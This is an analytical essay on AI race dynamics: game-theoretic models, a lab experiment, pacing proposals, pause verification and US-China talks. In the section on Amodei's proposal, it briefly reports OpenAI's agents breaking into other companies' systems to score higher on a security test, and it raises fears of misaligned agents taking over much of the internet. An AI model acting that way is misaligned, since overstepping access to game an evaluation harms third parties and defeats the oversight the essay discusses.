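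The public waited more than three months for a model as strong as Claude Mythos Preview. If the hazard were only just high enough to make restraint worthwhile, that delay would already be too long. An outside evaluator working inside each company could shorten it without publishing anything that helps a rival build its next model. Inspections are therefore more useful than a leaderboard, which shows who is ahead but not what anyone is training.

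### A laboratory race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of online volunteers acted as rival technology companies. They played almost the same racing game as the language models tested by Pham and colleagues. The main analysis covers 338 people, 44 percent of them from South Africa.

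As in that game, unsafe development moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one, and it usually paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The prize was £2, or £1 in a tie. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

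The preregistered tests found no effect. People played unsafely in 56 percent of rounds whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, and their general taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their behaviour. The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, played unsafely in 64 percent of rounds.

The rival's last move best predicted whether a player would make an unsafe choice. If the rival had just played unsafely, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent.

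The evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe play, is much weaker. After a round in which both players had played safely, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, which would take the same person's chance of playing unsafely from 50 to 57 percent. This increase was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. In simpler versions, being ahead went with slightly more unsafe play. But unsafe play also puts people ahead, so those who favour it will often be leading, which could hide a real effect of falling behind. A better test would give some players a head start at random.

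Players who are behind in the game have little reason to avoid recklessness, because losers never suffer a setback. The game also leaves out any harm to the rival or the public. A company has a board, engineers who may object, and far more than £2 at stake, and a government has even more at stake. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much risk either would take. It still suggests that people copy a rival's recklessness quite readily, even when the risk falls on them alone. If executives do the same, one visible shortcut could spread through a group of closely matched developers.

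### When a shared catastrophe does not deter

More danger makes firms more careful in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but not in David Tan's. Tan builds on a theory of investment in which a company facing a costly and irreversible mistake should wait until it knows more. The option to invest later is worth more when the possible losses are larger, and even two rivals may both wait for years. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that this reasoning fails if second place is worth almost nothing and the leader's mistake would ruin everyone.

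A simplified version shows why. Let *V* be the winner's prize, *S* what the loser gets, *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each developer and *p* its probability. A developer that releases first expects (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD*. If it waits and its rival releases instead, it expects (1 − *p*)*S* − *pD*. The difference is

(1 − p)(V − S)

and *D* has dropped out. In the earlier example of a 20 percent risk and a prize of 100, going first is worth −40 and waiting −120. If the catastrophe cost each developer 6,000 instead of 600, the figures would be −1,120 and −1,200. Going first is better by 80 in both cases. Tan calls the conditions under which developers release a system despite an expected loss the "suicide region". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, since a worse catastrophe turns more releases into expected losses without stopping any of them.

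The cancellation occurs only if a rival is close enough to release its own system and willing to do so. If the rival is a year behind, the leader can wait that long without losing the prize to it. If a year of testing cuts the risk to 10 percent, the leader's expected payoff rises from −40 to 30, or a little less after discounting, and the size of the catastrophe now matters a great deal. Tan's result therefore describes close rivals much better than distant ones.

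Race pressure also depends on when the developers decide whether to race. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will speed up whatever happens. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players decide beforehand. In that model, mutual restraint can last if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of being first.

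Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to make each developer pay for the damage its own system causes. Its rival wouldn't share that cost, so the cost wouldn't cancel out. In his two-player model, this liability would have to reach 2*D*. If the world were ruined, no company could pay the damages and no court would be left to collect them, but Tan thinks the threat of liability could still deter careless releases. The second remedy is to share the prize. If the winner had to give 40 of its 100 to the loser, the advantage of going first in the example would fall from 80 to 16.

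### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). They asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. OpenAI's agents had just broken into other companies' systems while trying to score higher on a security test, and Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither raced.

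Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, turned the idea into a plan in September. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within six to 12 months a misaligned group of agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over much of the internet. He does not want to stop training. He wants developers to take enough time to make each model safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it, and thinks that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

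1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Two months later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that how developers build AI matters enormously when many of them can build it. Anthropic also set itself a small speed limit, under which it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on improving later ones. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic is also delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six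 weeks, until January.

The first step works regardless of how many rivals there are or how far apart they are. It would also let rivals discover a broken promise sooner, which a slowdown needs in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

The second step is easiest among evenly matched rivals. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are so close that none would have much of a lead to give up or win back. An agreement among so few is also easier to reach and check. Meta and xAI are further behind and have more reason to refuse, because a limit that binds everyone equally would keep them behind. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's own company is currently winning. In Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium, by contrast, the leader lets the follower catch up before both settle into the slower pace. A pacing agreement might attract more followers if it also let them catch up first.

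A slowdown without Chinese participation needs a long lead. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and assumes, optimistically, that six generations of models remain once AI fully takes over its own improvement. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. Six waits of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two he hopes for. But the best Chinese models are probably five or six months behind, so a slowdown of that length in the United States alone could exceed the whole lead.

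### The objection that whoever slows down loses

In June, before Amodei published his plan, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was no chance of a slowdown because Elon Musk would never agree to one (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Musk did respond favourably to the plan in September, but that did not commit him to slowing down. House Speaker Mike Johnson made the same objection about countries, saying that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium (quoted in Qi 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

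The objection is correct if rivals are sure to keep racing. In one example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing, and then resumes racing itself, earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced throughout. Both firms would do better if the rival slowed down too. The loss from trying a slowdown can therefore be small, but a company that expects its rival to keep racing still has no selfish reason to try one.

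Anthropic's own steps would delay it little enough that it could take them alone. If all its research stopped for 14 days, its models would fall behind by about 9 percent in task length at METR's current rate. After six weeks, they would be about 30 percent behind. The actual setbacks should be smaller, since its researchers can keep working with older models. Even so, a six-week stop could lose Anthropic first place, since the top position can change within a day.

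Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the advantage that matters for the United States as a whole is its compute, not a lead of a few months. The country has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI takes over research, that compute will let it run a larger AI workforce and make faster progress, so it could give up some months of its lead now and regain them later. This fits the theory of automated research, in which a developer with more chips can overtake one that starts ahead.

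However, the American compute advantage is split among several developers. If five companies shared all American compute equally, each would have 1.8 times China's total, and in reality they use only part of it. Parrack considers the possibilities that China pools its chips while the United States does not and that export controls fail. Either would weaken his argument considerably.

The AI Futures Project doubts that any American lead could be long enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would require an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause first, partly to show Beijing that it is serious. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would want American developers to resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

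## Race pressure at superintelligence under four courses of events

Suppose three developers are level when AI takes over most AI research, much as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are now. By the time anyone is close to superintelligence, one project may be far ahead, two rivals may be level (such as an American and a Chinese project), many developers may still be close together, or many organisations may have strong AI while only a few can still compete for the lead. Race pressure will then depend on how many rivals are left and, at least as much, on how much they would gain from a month's head start.

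### The threshold at both moments

In Gan's model of the race, a developer delays another month only if that month cuts the cumulative hazard by at least some threshold. A higher threshold means harder racing. With three developers, the threshold is 8.25 percent.

Gan did not use his formula to compare an early stage with a later one, and most of the combinations in the table are not in his paper. They come from putting other values into

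Nr + k(N − 1)P / (P + NB)

Unless the table lists a different value, the discount rate *r* is 0.25 percent a month, contest sensitivity *k* is 0.075, and the prize *P* is three times *B*, the amount each developer keeps whether or not it wins.

| Developers near superintelligence | What else has changed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One | Nothing | 0.25 percent |
| Two | Nothing | 5.0 percent |
| Two | The prize is enormous | Just under 8.0 percent |
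| Two | Contest sensitivity is about 1.7 times as high | 8.25 percent |
| Two | Contest sensitivity has doubled | 9.5 percent |
| Five | Contest sensitivity has halved | 6.9 percent |
| Five | Nothing | 12.5 percent |

Going from three rivals to two lowers the threshold from 8.25 to 5.0 percent. The contest accounts for 4.5 points of that 5.0, and its part grows in proportion to *k*. To bring the threshold back to 8.25 percent, that part would have to reach 7.75 points, which requires *k* to be about 1.7 times Gan's value. At Gan's value of *k*, a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. If a year multiplied them by more than about 4.7, two rivals would race harder than three do at Gan's value.

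A larger prize can't cancel the fall by itself. The fraction *P*/(*P* + 2*B*) stays below one however large *P* gets, so the threshold for two stays below 8.0 percent. But if the prize were enormous, a rise in sensitivity of just over 3 percent would be enough to cancel the fall. Superintelligence could easily be worth far more than three times what the loser keeps.

This comparison is rough. Gan's developers choose one speed for the whole period, and here the contest changes partway through it.

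### What a head start might be worth

Faster progress alone could raise the sensitivity *k*. If a developer's odds depend on the ratio between its capability and its rival's, as in Polborn's model, a month's lead counts for more when capability doubles more quickly, and *k* rises in proportion to the pace of progress. If the doubling time of METR's measure of task length fell from 3.6 months to about 2.1, *k* would pass the break-even point for two rivals. Davidson expects full automation to speed up progress by at least that much, even without an intelligence explosion.

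A short lead might also be decisive immediately, which is what states fear most about a rival's superintelligence. But Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think spying would make any such advantage short-lived. If a rival can steal or copy the leading system within weeks, arriving first is worth little and sensitivity falls.

Sharing the gains would have a similar effect. If arriving early did not improve a developer's chance at the prize, the threshold for three developers would be 0.75 percent. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe would then be 12 percent instead of 75 percent.

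The number of rivals and the value of a month's lead probably won't change independently. Secrecy and fast progress leave fewer followers and make a lead harder to erase. Copying keeps followers in the race and makes a lead less valuable. Counting developers therefore tends to exaggerate the difference in race pressure between a small field and a large one.

### From race pressure to risk

In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is roughly 53 percent at a threshold of 5.0 percent, 66 percent at 6.9 percent, and 80 percent at 9.5 percent, compared with 6 percent under a common rule.

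Risk also depends on what each month of delay achieves. Gan puts three quarters of the danger in the second half of his capability scale, which a developer at full speed crosses in the last three of 18 months. The same threshold is therefore much more worrying near superintelligence than at the start. But a month of safety research can remove more danger when there is more danger to remove, which may persuade even a developer with a high threshold to wait.

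The figures also assume that extra developers add no danger of their own, and they leave out deliberate misuse.

### One developer far ahead

A developer could get far ahead of its competitors if it automated research first, had more compute than anyone else and kept its best models internal. It could also be left without competitors if they ran out of money or a government merged them into it.

A time lag that lengthens from one generation of models to the next would be better evidence of this course than a widening capability gap, since faster progress alone widens the gap. Other signs would be a fall in the effective number of competitors by compute, from about 4.5 at the end of 2025 toward one, and more deals in which a weaker developer rents its data centres to a stronger one, as xAI already does with Anthropic.

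Pressure on the leader would end far below its starting level if nobody could catch up. How long a lead that takes depends partly on how followers make progress. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower does some research of its own, and copying closes about a tenth of the gap each month. If the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy, so the follower slows down. In a simplified version with constant speeds, the time it needs to catch up is its original lag multiplied by

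(1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

where *u* is the amount of progress that comes from copying divided by the amount that comes from the follower's own research. If copying supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress, *u* is 3.9 and the follower needs twice its lag, or 12 months. A follower that copies nothing needs only the original six.

In the full model, a leader that uses a 12-month pause for safety research cuts the overall chance of a catastrophe from 80 percent to 29 percent. That is a large reduction for a six-month lead, but the leader can pause only once. If it instead slowed to the pace that a common rule would set, the follower would overtake it after about 14 months. The best constant pace that keeps the leader in front leaves a 57 percent chance of catastrophe, more than half of which comes from the follower's AI.

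A merger of the American developers would therefore fall well short of this course if a Chinese project stayed six months behind and kept racing. A leader would need to be more than four years ahead to take the full 69 months of the common rule while others rushed through in 18.

The drawback of this course is that one body would control the only system of its kind. Forethought opposed a single Western project mainly because of the power it would hold, and even that project would have had a foreign rival. How much this concentration of power should count against the course depends on how dangerous the race is. If a permanent seizure of power is as bad as losing control of AI, then in Gan's main scenario having one developer is still better than having three unless it raises the chance of such a seizure by at least 69 percentage points. In his lower-risk scenario, where racing carries a 25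 percent chance of catastrophe, an increase of 21 points would be enough to make having one developer worse.

### Two level rivals

Two rivals might remain because the third ran out of money. The US and Chinese governments might instead each combine their countries' developers. A competitor with plenty of chips could also catch up with the leader overnight by stealing its model.

Signs of a contest between states would include Beijing steering Huawei's chips to one company and Washington using defence powers to give one project priority. Both sides would probably stop selling their best models. If the field were instead narrowing to two American companies, the third leading company would fall behind over several releases and start renting out its data centres.

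Whether pressure ends higher or lower depends on what kind of competitors the remaining two are. Two companies that still sell to the public can learn from each other's products, and their customers can switch, so sensitivity may stay below the break-even point, and pressure would then be lower than at the start. Two states that keep their systems secret and fear for their survival have a larger prize at stake and less chance of catching up after falling behind, so pressure would more likely be higher than it was among three companies.

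### Whether two rivals can agree

A slowdown is easier to negotiate in a small group because there are fewer relationships to monitor. Two rivals have one, three have three, and seven have 21. Gan draws on 1985 work by the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, who found that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share high stakes. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, limited their nuclear arsenals. But nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, so a large group can also agree if its members can check that the others are complying.

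Companies in the same country share a government, which could set one limit on how fast they develop AI, inspect every facility and fine violators. In Gan's race model, such a rule works equally well for any number of developers, so seven companies under one law could be safer than two states without one. However, companies that agree among themselves to slow down may face legal action under competition law, a risk governments don't have.

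*Agreements Have a Clock* examines the harder case of two countries that pause work on stronger AI and continue safety research. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly breaks the pause gets 3.2, unless inspectors find out while the other side still has time to respond. In that case the other side resumes development, and the cheat gets 1.0. If *q* is the chance that inspectors find out in time, a country keeps its promise when

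3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q ≤ 2.5

which requires *q* to be at least 32 percent. The less time inspectors have, the more intensive their work must be to reach that figure. But a country gains only 1.5 from avoiding the race and won't spend more than that on monitoring. At the costs Gan assumes, the agreement works only while each side has at least 6.9 months to discover and answer a breakout.

Neither country's visible capability changes during the pause, but both countries keep adding chips, so a follower that cheats later can catch the paused leader faster. A follower six months behind would need 12 months if it cheated at the start, 7.1 months if it cheated after 18 months of compliance, and 5.7 months after two years.

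| The two countries | Time to answer a breakout at the start | Agreement lasts until |
|---|---|---|
| Follower six months behind, relying mostly on copying | 12 months | Month 18.9 |
| The same, with monitoring at half the cost | 12 months | Month 31.8 |
| Follower six months behind, with the leader's compute | 4.4 months | Never starts |
| Level, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12 months | Month 12.4 |
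| Level, and a six-month lead is decisive | 6 months | Never starts |

The rivals with the most reason to agree may therefore be the least able to, because if a short lead is decisive, they race hardest and have the least time to detect cheating. Cheaper monitoring helps most in this case. If monitoring cost half as much, each side would need only about 3.4 months to respond, and a leader could make an agreement even with a follower that had as much compute.

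The agreement could also commit the follower to doing as much safety research as the leader. If inspectors verified this, the pause in the main example would last until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. It would still be far shorter than the five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, that the AI Futures Project has proposed for the United States and China.

Gan chose these payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates matter less than the direction in which each change moves them. The example also sets a low standard for inspections. If inspectors have a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat, a country that cheats gets away with it about two times out of three. Those odds make cheating a poor bet, but few governments would accept them for their own security. Cutting a cheat's chance of getting away with it to one in ten at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, at more than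 three times the cost either country would accept.

The threat to resume racing must also be credible. At the level of danger in Gan's main scenario, a government that caught its rival cheating early in the pause would rather keep waiting than join a race that would probably end in catastrophe. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and at the assumed monitoring cost, the agreement then works for only about four months.

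Inspectors could probably find a large secret project. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an analysis that found they could detect a hidden site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, less than 1 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. That figure comes from a single study, and the paper doesn't settle how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement or what would happen after a violation. In Gan's model, only the response to a violation deters cheating. Better AI might make monitoring easier, and Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could help states make binding commitments.

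### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

During a visit to Beijing in May 2026, President Trump agreed with President Xi to start official talks on AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two countries had held no such talks for more than two years. The previous round took place in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations were poorly matched, because the American side sent technical experts while the Chinese side included political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that the Geneva channel ended with the change of American president. The one concrete result of that period was a statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans must control any decision to use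 nuclear weapons.

Expectations for the new talks were low. Before they began in September, the consultant Paul Triolo said in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* that the United States and China might manage to define a frontier model. The two governments agreed to keep talking and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Yet according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House had said that the two leaders agreed on the term "Super Intelligence".

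At the same meeting, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) described him as turning down closer cooperation.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said the two sides would exchange methods for testing models before release. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). A week after his speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

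Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, but Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just beforehand, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how that would work.

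The warning channel could be valuable if it keeps one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. But these agreements don't require either side to slow down, so they hardly test whether two rivals can trust each other to pause.

The American companies' accord with the White House also doesn't limit the speed of AI development, but it does provide for outside auditors, while neither government has agreed to any inspection by the other. Since a slowdown depends on monitoring, the companies, which are all under one law, seem closer to a workable agreement than the two states, even though there are more than two companies.

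### Many developers stay close

Many frontier competitors could remain if developers kept publishing strong models soon after training them, or if the leaders kept selling models that others could copy. Newcomers could also get help from automated researchers and funding from governments.

The clearest sign of a widening field would be a growing number of projects within about three months of the leader on private tests. New developers would also reach that group soon after their founding, as xAI once did, and the leader would keep changing. More companies running somebody else's open model would not count as widening.

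If a head start were worth as much as before, five developers would face a threshold of 12.5 percent, 1.5 times the starting level. The threshold falls below the starting level only if sensitivity to a head start drops by more than about 38 percent, so that a year's lead multiplies a developer's odds by less than about 1.75. That could happen if developers stay close together because they copy one another. If sensitivity halved, the threshold would be 6.9 percent for five developers but 8.5 percent for seven.

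Pressure in this course could therefore end a little lower or much higher than it began. Polborn's model gives a more favorable picture of incentives in a large field, but a large field also has more systems that could escape control. More parties would also have to agree to a slowdown, probably including at least two governments.

### Strong AI for many, the lead for a few

In the remaining course of events, strong AI becomes as common as smartphones, but only two or three developers can build the next generation. This course requires the least change from conditions at the end of 2026, when old capabilities are already getting cheaper and staying in the lead is getting more expensive. The leading developers would only have to hold back their best models for longer.

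The leaders' share of the world's compute would rise, and the lag between their internal models and the best downloadable model would grow. The trend would be easy to misread because hospitals, ministries and small countries would also run better AI every year, making the market look more open than ever.

The threshold would start at the same 8.25 percent as before for three developers and at 5.0 percent for two. The prize changes most, because leading the market is worth less if customers can do most of their work with cheap models. If the prize shrank from three times *B* to *B*, the threshold would fall to 4.5 percent for three developers and 3.0 percent for two. Gan calculates a 49 percent chance of catastrophe for three developers with a prize of that size.

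However, cheap AI for everyone does not reduce the military value of superintelligence. If states were competing, the prize might grow instead, and the threshold for three contenders could approach 15.75 percent. Race pressure would probably end lower than it started in a commercial contest and higher in a military one.

Wide access to strong AI also gives outsiders some protection against the leaders. They can find flaws in the leaders' products, defend their own networks and notice abuses of power. How well this works depends on the pace of progress. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a year-old model can handle tasks a tenth as long as the newest model can. If it doubled every month, the year-old model could handle tasks only about 1/4,000 as long.
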